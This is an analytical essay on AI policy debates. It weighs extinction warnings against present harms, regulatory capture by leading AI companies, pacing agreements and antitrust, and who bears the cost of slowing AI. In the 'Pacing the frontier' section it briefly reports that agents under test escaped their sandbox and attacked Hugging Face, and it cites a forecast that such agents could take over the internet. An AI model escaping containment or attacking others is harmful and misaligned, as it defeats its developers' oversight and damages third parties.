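Warnings about extinction do not seem to have crowded out other concerns in Washington in 2023. President Biden's executive order that October required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, but it also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and privacy.

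At the British summit, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that they did not mean to play down present harms, which they thought other international bodies and national governments could handle better. That division of work is reasonable if the others do their share, but issues left to existing committees miss the front-page coverage that a summit can bring.

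American state legislators have done much more about present harms than about catastrophe. In 2025 all 50 states considered bills on AI, and 38 adopted about 100 measures. Only California and New York passed laws about catastrophic risk from frontier models. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. Congress passed no comparable law on extinction.

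Within a few weeks in the autumn of 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, acted on bills about both catastrophic risk and present harms. He signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, and a law that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. He vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to dismiss or discipline workers, saying that it was too broad. In August 2025, Colorado's legislators postponed a law against algorithmic discrimination after businesses complained about the burden. In both states the visible obstacle was resistance from business, which did not depend on arguments about extinction.

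Federal policy gives the critics a better case. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended both its sections on civil rights and those on dangerous models. But his *AI Action Plan* that July treated the two concerns differently. It called for government evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, and for the national standards agency to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk.

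Fear of extinction did not cause this, since the administration was hostile to diversity programmes everywhere. But if "AI safety" can mean only weapons and cyberattacks, a government can stop addressing discrimination and still claim to take AI risk seriously. Warnings about catastrophe may therefore make it easier to neglect present harms, even when they don't cause the neglect. This effect is harder to measure than a missing grant or a lost vote, but it is the most credible version of the charge about legislation.

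### Harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether present harms and existential risk are separate subjects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe.

A **decisive** catastrophe is abrupt and has one main cause, usually a superintelligent system whose goals conflict with human survival. Ord means this kind when he describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". An **accumulative** catastrophe builds up from many smaller disruptions, none of which could destroy civilisation alone. They weaken institutions over the years until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

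Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with an imagined world in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible. Household devices are full of security holes, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 percent of people own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer believe official announcements begin to riot. Governments busy with their own crises cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

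Adding up the separate harms would underestimate the danger because the steps interact. Citizens might sit out a week without power if they trust their government, but after seeing a hundred faked speeches they may not believe the prime minister who asks them to stay at home. Like the "boring apocalypses" of Liu and colleagues, this account draws attention to weak institutions as well as spectacular hazards.

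Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or preventing recovery, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The accumulative story is a credible account of how a crisis could spread into a global catastrophe, but it needs more argument to show that the catastrophe would be irreversible. Most economies recovered from Covid within a few years, and a country that loses its power grid can usually rebuild it.

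A second objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions well enough to predict a collapse. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real and that a simpler model would hide it. Regulators could look for warning signs in each sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. The dangers of superintelligence would still require central controls like those on nuclear weapons.

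If Kasirzadeh is right, even someone who cares only about survival has a reason to work on some present harms. Existential-risk researchers would have reason to study deepfakes and mass surveillance, and audits that protect voters now might also help prevent a collapse. This would remove part of the dispute, because some of the work that protects people alive today would also serve those whose main worry is a future machine that may never exist.

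Suppose a regulator has enough inspectors to examine only one of two systems. A hospital's software misses cancers in a small ethnic minority, and 20 people will die as a result. An electricity company's software has hurt nobody, but it has a flaw that would make a large blackout harder to end. On the accumulative view, the electricity company may well come first, because the hospital's victims are too few to weaken society as a whole. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications.

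DAIR's statement argued that companies are wronging underpaid data workers now, not that these workers matter because their poverty might one day help to bring down civilisation. If an injury gets onto the agenda only by contributing to a collapse, survival still ranks first, and the people with the smallest or least connected problems still wait.

The accumulative view also does not settle how to divide resources. Kasirzadeh wants safety researchers to give "equal attention" to superintelligence and to how social harms compound, but the paper does not estimate how likely either kind of catastrophe is. Someone who thinks a rogue superintelligence is ten times more likely than a slow collapse could accept the distinction and still want to spend most of the money on superintelligence.

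### Big bang, low bar

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replies to the *Nature* editorial and defends attention to extinction. He appeals to the risk-management principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers warned that the cold might make the rubber seals in its rockets fail. They could not prove it, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

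Price thinks the standard should be much stricter for AI because a catastrophe could kill eight billion people instead of seven people. He suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is about one in ten million per flight. He thinks no one should accept a higher risk from a technology that might destroy the species.

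Price concludes that the two sides carry different burdens of proof. People who warn of extinction need only show that the risk is not negligible, whereas people who want to set it aside must be almost certain they are right. Since leading AI scientists are among those giving the warning, he calls *Nature*'s dismissal "little short of reckless". He accepts that the principle could be abused, because someone could forbid almost anything by inventing a large enough disaster. To prevent this, he would rely on experts, and he points out that the probabilities they give for AI are far from tiny.

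This is a strong reply to anyone who says that people should stop talking about extinction, but a weaker one to the charge of displacement, because a risk can deserve serious attention without deserving priority. If the probability of extinction is one in ten million, Price's threshold, the expected loss among the 8.2 billion people now alive is 820 lives, about as many as die on the world's roads every six hours. A danger of that size deserves some attention, but it would not justify closing a road-safety department to fund work on it. To justify more attention, defenders have to argue for a higher probability, such as the 5 percent that many AI researchers have given.

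His asymmetry also holds only if a false alarm does much less harm than a missed disaster. He borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's example of emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. But if doctors keep everyone with chest pain overnight, they may have no bed for a stroke patient. Critics and their opponents disagree about whether warnings about extinction similarly draw attention away from present harms. The effect appears to be small for public opinion and private grants, but could be larger in governments that treat catastrophe as the whole of AI risk.

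Attention to extinction might be justified even if it displaces some attention to present harms. If the chance of extinction were 5 percent and legislators could halve it by postponing a bill on face recognition for a year, most people would probably accept the delay, perhaps including some at risk of wrongful arrest. Hardly anyone would accept it if the chance were one in a billion. Much of the disagreement about distraction is therefore about how likely extinction is, although people who agreed on the probability could still disagree about which bill should come first.

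Price wants a single community of researchers and regulators to deal with both short-term and long-term risks, and calls the recent polarisation unnecessary. This is close to the wide-angle lens that Jecker and colleagues recommend. Neither proposal covers how to divide a budget when the two kinds of risk require different work, or who should decide.

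## Does survival-first framing serve the leading AI companies?

Officials deciding which of AI's dangers to prioritize often ask the companies that build it for advice. Critics suspect those companies of using fear of extinction to get rules that suit them. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator, or a set of rules, comes to serve the industry it is supposed to restrain. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires the regulation that governs it and operates it for its own benefit.

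Stigler's explanation was that a few companies share the gains from such rules, while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. Suppose a rule that keeps out competitors earns each of three companies an extra $200 million a year and costs each of 300 million customers $2. The total gain equals the total loss, but each company can afford lobbyists, and hardly anyone will spend an afternoon fighting a rule to save $2. A company that asks for regulation may therefore be acting in its own interest. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) notes that reported spending on US federal lobbying reached $5.3 billion in 2025, and doubts that companies spent it to get fewer rules.

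### Four ways to profit from a warning

The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) objects that the proposals of Anthropic's chief executive would burden small companies more than large ones. An outside safety audit, for example, might cost $5 million, which is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion and half for one that takes in $10 million. The smaller company might have to abandon its product. Il Foglio adds that a company that has already accepted a constraint gains an advantage if the state imposes it on competitors too.

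Warnings also give authority to the people who issue them. If a danger is new and highly technical, ministers will turn to the few people who have built such systems, who will then help decide which models count as dangerous and which tests they must pass. A warning may also work as advertising, because a system powerful enough to end civilisation would presumably be useful for commercial tasks such as writing software.

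A company might also prefer legislators to focus on future systems rather than its liability for current ones. If bereaved families were suing a chatbot's maker for $500 million, a law that protected any company with a clean audit from such claims would be well worth $5 million to the company. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) repeats a point made by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause. But a law meant to prevent catastrophes can add to a company's liability, as California's SB 1047 would have done.

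The fourth advantage is permission to coordinate. Antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less or improve their products more slowly, because customers lose when companies stop competing. Suppose each of three companies spends $10 billion on a new model every six months, mainly to keep up with the other two. If they agreed to wait nine months between models, each would save almost $7 billion a year without falling behind. They would also have three more months to test each model, so a researcher who cares about safety and a finance director who only wants higher profits could both support the agreement.

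### What a size threshold changes

Legislators can reverse the effect of compliance costs by exempting small companies. The table shows the effect of requiring the $5 million audit only for companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost if every company must buy an audit | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% of revenue | Nothing |
| $499 million | 1% | Nothing |
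| $501 million | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Illinois' SB 315 also uses a $500 million threshold. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic supported both bills and New York's RAISE Act. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a federal framework for developers that use more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly asked regulators to reduce the hurdles for smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

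These thresholds are a good answer to the claim that safety rules would crush a start-up with ten employees, but they are less help to a challenger that has just crossed them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That comes to $200 million a year, or 40 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. A smaller company would presumably need fewer evaluators, but a law that made Anthropic's arrangements the standard could still put serious pressure on the companies most likely to catch up.

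The American Conservative also warns that a threshold can determine which firms belong to a cartel. During the Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high, and limited his plan to firms with at least 50 employees. Exempt firms can undercut a cartel if they can make the same product, which weakens the comparison. But few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so an exemption for small companies exposes the incumbents to little competition.

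Exempting small developers also conflicts with the purpose of the law. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is just as dangerous when its developer has only $10 million in revenue. Anthropic proposes to eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on what a model can do, since developers will probably need less computing power to make a dangerous model. A small developer with a very capable model might then need the audit, unless the revenue test still exempted it. The government could avoid choosing between safety and competition by paying for the audits from a levy of 0.1 percent of revenue, which would cost the $5 billion company $5 million and the $10 million company $10,000.

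### Licences and SB 1047

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Two months later, according to The American Conservative, Dario Amodei of Anthropic recommended controls on AI development and a "testing and auditing regime". Licensing would have protected OpenAI from some new competitors but also let officials refuse OpenAI's next model. Altman said the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory Google Brain, accused large companies of spreading fear of extinction to obtain rules that would damage open-source competitors.

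Time magazine reported that OpenAI had meanwhile lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. The company supported regulation in general but opposed some of the actual rules. But companies that opposed licensing had interests too. Meta was giving its models away, and a licensing system might have stopped it from doing so.

SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, is a better test because legislators voted on its text. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so almost every start-up was exempt. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, though companies that wanted safety rules to keep out competitors should have welcomed it. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.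 More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported the bill.

Governor Newsom objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. The cost threshold that addressed the complaint about competition was therefore one of his reasons for rejecting the bill.

Someone who believes in capture can reply that the companies opposed SB 1047 because it threatened them with liability, and that they would support a law requiring only what they already did. This is plausible, but the claim of capture has to be open to counter-evidence. If supporting and opposing a law both count as evidence of capture, we can't use a company's behaviour to test the claim.

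If the reply is right, companies will accept disclosure and resist liability and government vetoes. SB 1047 fits that prediction, but Anthropic's 2026 framework does not fit it well, because it would let an agency block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, including Anthropic's own. Leading companies and their executives have also funded opposing campaigns. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules and started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

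### Pacing the frontier

Anthropic had moved towards stricter rules by the summer of 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 agents escaped and hundreds of them took part in the attack. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *Pacing the Frontier*, arguing that the industry should improve its models more slowly. It links to an open letter of the same name. Such a letter earns its signatories goodwill without obliging anyone to act.

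In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) offered a more specific plan. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once and asked governments to require it of competitors.

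Safety rules that slow every AI company can also keep the leaders in front, as a yellow flag does in motor racing by slowing the cars and forbidding overtaking. The New Indian Express says that a rule requiring certificates for capable models "freezes the rank order" on the day it takes effect. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but describes the plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Anthropic would still give something up, since evaluators could report its accidents and a speed limit would restrict the companies closest to reaching it.

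Amodei's passage about China goes beyond the case for survival. He wanted companies to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the US and its allies, and he supported limits on exports of advanced chips. These limits could also make it harder for some competitors to win Anthropic's customers. Beijing dismissed his appeal as fearmongering.

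Amodei's defenders can argue that an American lead improves humanity's chances of survival, because companies that are a year ahead can spend up to a year on safety before a less careful developer catches up. This argument assumes that Chinese developers are less careful and that American companies would use their lead for safety. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". The New Indian Express cites a mathematical model in which a country that is behind stops racing when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when it runs short of chips. That result would favour sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing, an idea Amodei's essay mentions in one sentence.

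Most of the controversy in Washington was about antitrust. Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement as an illegal restriction of output, and that existing law only partly protects research partnerships. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Amodei therefore asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new rules and an antitrust exemption together, because the rules would keep out challengers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few companies write the rules under a waiver.

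OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company could discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without an antitrust exemption. His remark makes Amodei's request for one harder to justify, but it also counts against the idea that the companies are part of a single plot. Talking about tests is legally much safer than agreeing on release dates, so the two companies may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to put an exemption into law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request "a ruse", and Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that the companies sought a broad exemption. An exemption that covered talks about test results would do customers little harm, but one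 that allowed secret agreements on release dates could harm them a great deal.

OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules three days before Amodei's essay appeared. Such rules would bind competitors that ignored voluntary promises, and a single national standard is cheaper to follow than many state laws. If the national standard replaced state laws, OpenAI could also escape stricter duties in California or New York. But it would lose the freedom to change its own safety policy whenever it became inconvenient.

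Amodei has rejected that exchange, at least in its broadest form. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for federal legislation in November, including limits on using AI to build more capable AI. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents these principles as a minimum and opposes a broad ban on state laws. A company that hoped to control one friendly federal regulator would normally want such a ban.

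### Telephone calls and the White House accord

Companies have also used their influence to prevent safety rules. In May 2026 President Trump cancelled an order that would have let federal agencies test frontier models for up to 90 days before release, with companies taking part voluntarily. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* cites reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former adviser David Sacks had called him to object. Musk and Meta denied influencing the decision, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*.

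Lehane broadly supported the order, while other companies wanted to cut the 90-day wait to 14 days. If a new model keeps its lead for six months, a 90-day wait could take up half that time, so a company could oppose the review for commercial reasons, whatever it believes about extinction.

A later proposal for an oversight body met similar resistance. Constantin (*Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, 2026) found that industry would have run either version under consideration. Duprey (*Gang of 3*, 2026) reported that the idea disappeared after Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the White House. According to The New Indian Express, they objected that the body would entrench the top three laboratories. They may have been right, but they also had commercial reasons to object, since Nvidia sells the chips that companies need for a race, and Meta and Musk's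 company were trying to catch up.

On 29 September several of these executives signed a White House accord on AI, promising internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026) quotes Trump as saying the companies were "going to police themselves". He called the agreement morally binding, though nobody can enforce it in court. Zuckerberg, who helped shape the accord (Gold, 2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*), presented it as a way to assure customers that AI works as intended and as a starting point for common standards. Musk said the companies would be "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than grading their own.

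The accord's signatories pay for the audits and risk some embarrassment if they break their word. In exchange, they can reassure customers and get a head start in writing any later law, since the text allows its steps to be turned into legislation. The accord looks more like capture than a statutory audit would, because the companies helped to design a standard that only they can enforce.

Competition may also weaken it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the scientists who agreed on safety rules for DNA research at Asilomar in 1975 with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. The scientists were competing for discoveries, whereas the AI companies, like Boeing, are competing for sales.

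### What restraint has cost the companies

The companies have acted on their warnings even when doing so was expensive, which they would have little reason to do if the warnings were only a sales technique. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training and its work on a new model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight. The Korea Times reports that in September OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra 6.1 because it had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests. Amodei has said that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

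These delays do set companies back, though self-interest can explain some of them. A company whose agents attack strangers may face lawsuits and lose customers, so it would want to fix the problem even if it cared nothing about extinction. Amodei's broader claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead is the company's own account. Karpf notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares as it called for a slowdown.

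Anthropic has also clashed with the government that critics say it wants to capture. Il Foglio reports that in February 2026 the US Department of War asked the company to allow every lawful military use of its AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in March, which The New Indian Express calls a hole in the capture story. The dispute is limited evidence against capture, however, because a company can lose a fight with the Pentagon and still influence Congress or a state legislature.

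Many people who warn of existential risk do not profit from the companies' success. Yoshua Bengio is a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. When the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. He believed refusing would cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let him keep them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes his warning that "we could all die in the immediate future".

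Critics can look for other motives. The Blaze argues that AI alarm has become a route to fame and political influence, and asks Coxon which decisions endangered people and what evidence he has. His resignation is some evidence that he is sincere, but he should still answer those questions.

### Critics who want opposite things

Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found that responses to Amodei's September essay ranged from calling it a marketing ploy before a share sale to calling its proposal far too lax. People who agree that the leading companies are serving themselves may still disagree about nearly everything else.

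AI-ethics critics such as Timnit Gebru and her colleagues say that survival-first framing serves the leading AI companies, and they want governments to restrain those companies more. Opponents of regulation make the same accusation in order to restrain governments. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that Amodei's plan would rely on institutions that his company and associates control, and The American Conservative expects new rules to strangle young companies.

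| Critic | Suspicion | Preferred alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Karpf | Voluntary oversight will serve the industry | Government enforcement and liability for harm |
| The American Conservative | Rules and waivers will create a cartel | Open competition, including open-source models |
| Gomez | Incumbents will write the rules for everyone | Rules that a wider group helps to write |
| thezvi | Anthropic's safety standards are far too low | Much stronger safety standards |

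A government therefore can't decide what to do based on the accusation alone. If it abandoned audits because they might favour Anthropic, that wouldn't bring about the enforcement Karpf wants. If it gave the FTC more money and made companies pay for the harm their products cause, The American Conservative might complain that large companies could afford better lawyers. Both critics could accept some narrower measures, such as refusing a broad antitrust exemption.

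### Does it matter who gives the warning?

If AI chief executives hope to profit from warning of extinction, that is a reason to check their warnings, but an AI system could still kill everyone even if all of them had that motive. Similarly, a locksmith has an interest in saying that your door is easy to force, which is a reason to test the door, but the locksmith may still be right.

A speaker's motives affect how much weight to give a warning when listeners have to take the speaker's word for it. Suppose someone starts with a 5 percent estimate of the danger. If companies would issue warnings 90 percent of the time when the danger was real and 60 percent of the time when it wasn't, hearing one should raise the estimate only to about 7 percent. If an employee would resign and warn the public 30 percent of the time when the danger was real and 5 percent of the time when it wasn't, the resignation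 and warning should raise the estimate to 24 percent.

These numbers are invented, and the second calculation applies to an employee chosen in advance. If each of a company's 3,000 employees had a 0.1 percent chance of leaving with such a warning when there was no danger, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 95 percent. One dramatic resignation is therefore weak evidence, though repeated resignations over time, or documents that others could check, would be much stronger.

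Some claims in Amodei's essay require more trust than others. METR (an organisation that evaluates AI models), OpenAI and Hugging Face have each published an account of the July attack, so readers don't have to rely on Anthropic for it. But Amodei also fears that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet, and Il Foglio objects that he does not explain how he arrived at this forecast. Readers have reason to ask him for an explanation, because he has an interest in being believed.

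A company's self-interest matters most when it moves from describing a danger to choosing a remedy. Fear of a runaway system could support an audit, a liability law or a halt to training, and these would affect the company's profits very differently. A legislature can reasonably accept Amodei's warning and still ask competitors, injured users and independent economists whether the risk could be reduced as much without a waiver. It can also make any waiver expire after a year and require companies to publish the agreements they make.

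Someone also has to check that the companies comply. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but The New Indian Express points out that bank examiners work for the supervisory authority, whereas an AI company would invite its evaluators and sign their contracts. The American Conservative questions METR's independence because METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

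Karpf expects pay to undermine evaluators even if nobody interferes with their reports. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earned a fifth as much for similar work alongside the company's staff would eventually apply for one of those jobs, and might hesitate to annoy a future employer. A government could reduce the temptation by hiring the evaluators itself, paying them from a levy on the companies, and barring them from joining a company within two years of inspecting it. It would have to offer high salaries to attract anyone, but 100 evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, a fifth of what Anthropic is reportedly paying Accenture.

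## Who bears the cost when AI is slowed or restricted?

Rules that slow AI also affect people who neither build it nor regulate it. A cancer patient in Lagos gains as much as a banker in Zurich from avoiding extinction, but she may lose much more if a cure arrives two years late. Critics of survival-first framing therefore say that caution benefits everyone, but much of the harm it causes falls on the people who most need what AI might bring.

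The Czech column *Zpomalit AI je neetické, ale závodit bez pravidel také* ("Slowing AI is unethical, but so is racing without rules"), published in Hospodářské noviny, cites an after-school programme that the World Bank tested in Edo State, Nigeria, in 2024. Secondary-school students who worked with an AI tutor learned in six weeks what takes others a year and a half to two years. Teachers worked with them throughout, so the gains can't be credited to the software alone.

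A pause on training larger models would not have switched off that tutor, because it ran on AI that already existed. *What the India AI summit taught us* (Latif, 2026) reports that a programme called AIM for Scale sent monsoon forecasts by text message to 38 million Indian farmers in 2025. Those forecasts also used existing AI, so a pause would not have stopped them. The objection that a pause distributes burdens unfairly has to rest on benefits, such as new medicines, that need models nobody has built yet.

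### Two countries and one delay

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries each have 50 million people and that a pause would delay a new health technology by two years. The technology would save 40,000 lives a year in the poorer country, where infections kill many children, and 5,000 in the richer one.

The delay causes 80,000 deaths in the poorer country, or 0.16 percent of its people, and 10,000 in the richer one, or 0.02 percent. Since extinction would kill everyone, the pause must lower the risk of extinction by 0.16 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation as it loses in the poorer country, and by 0.02 points in the richer one.

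If the pause lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 50,000 people on average in each country. The richer country then has a net gain of 40,000 lives and the poorer one a net loss of 30,000. Because the combined result is a gain of 10,000, an official who looked only at the total would approve the pause despite the poorer country's loss.

| Assumption | Break-even for the poorer country (percentage points) | Break-even for the richer country (percentage points) |
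|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| The pause delays the technology by only six months | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| We count years of life instead of lives | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| Only a quarter of the benefit reaches the poorer country | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| None of the benefit reaches the poorer country | 0 | 0.02 |

The third row shows the case where the technology mostly saves children in the poorer country, who gain 60 years each, and old people in the richer one, who gain 10. The average person has 50 years left in the poorer country and 40 in the richer. Counting this way makes the delay look even more unfair.

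The last two rows matter most. If the technology never reaches the poorer country, its people lose nothing by waiting and should welcome any pause that lowers the risk.

The history of HIV treatment suggests a serious possibility that slowing AI would not make many poor people wait longer for its benefits. From 1996, combinations of drugs kept most patients in rich countries alive. At the end of 2003, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them, roughly 2 percent of those who needed them. The drugs had cost more than $10,000 a year until Indian manufacturers offered them for $350, and there were few clinics to prescribe them. If chemists had found the combinations two years later, many Africans might have waited no longer than they did, because price and a lack of clinics were already delaying their treatment.

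In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guessed that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. If the other half never arrived, the poorer country's break-even would be 0.08 points. A lag alone doesn't lower the break-even. If a medicine always reaches a country seven years after its invention and is invented two years later, that country still loses two years of treatment, and the resulting deaths just come later than in the richer country. The delay does no harm only if something other than the invention, such as a missing clinic, determines when treatment begins.

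Delo's *Nevarnosti prezgodnje avtomatizacije*, a Slovenian column on premature automation, argues that the main risk for many developing economies is adopting AI before they have the digital records, institutions and jobs to benefit from it. They might end up exporting raw data and importing algorithms. On this view, a delay could help, provided governments used the time to prepare. But the argument is mostly about office work and industry, and waiting for better institutions does not help a child with malaria.

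### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's earlier calculations made a tiny cut in extinction risk worth more than almost anything else, because they included future people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) leaves future people out and asks when people now alive should want superintelligence. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what we wanted might cure disease and ageing.

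His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is how long they would live if they always had a healthy 20-year-old's risk of dying. Launching increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

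A more realistic model allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of an immediate launch, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm is negative, it is best to launch at once. If an immediate launch has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and safety work halves that risk every year, Bostrom's formula gives very different answers for different life expectancies.

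| Years a person can expect to live without superintelligence | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.2 years | 2.2% |
| 40 | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 20 | 1.6 years | 6.6% |
| 5 | None | 20% |

A healthy teenager and a dying grandfather therefore want different policies, even if they agree on every fact and care only about themselves. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch. He finds that people in poorer countries have fewer years left to live on average, although their younger populations narrow the gap. He adds that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, should want to move even faster.

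Bostrom considers an exception, the view that a life is complete at about 70. On that view, the old have little to gain from superintelligence and the young have much to lose, so it is best to wait significantly longer. He rejects the view, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people today are so often ill and lonely.

In several of his models, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, so that researchers can test the finished system. He warns that a badly designed pause could push work into military programmes or less careful countries, and he says the models do not by themselves support any particular policy. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) identifies another drawback of waiting: AI systems already built can still cause a disaster while their developer pauses.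 The paper weighs that risk against future dangers.

### Who would live to 1,400?

Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but says that who benefits is outside the paper's scope. That omission undermines his prioritarian argument for haste, which assumes that the poor would get the treatment. The table shows, for different chances of being treated, the highest risk of extinction at which launching immediately would still lengthen a person's expected life.

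| Chance of getting the treatment | If it extends life to 1,400 years | If it adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 33% |
| 10% | 77% | 5% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

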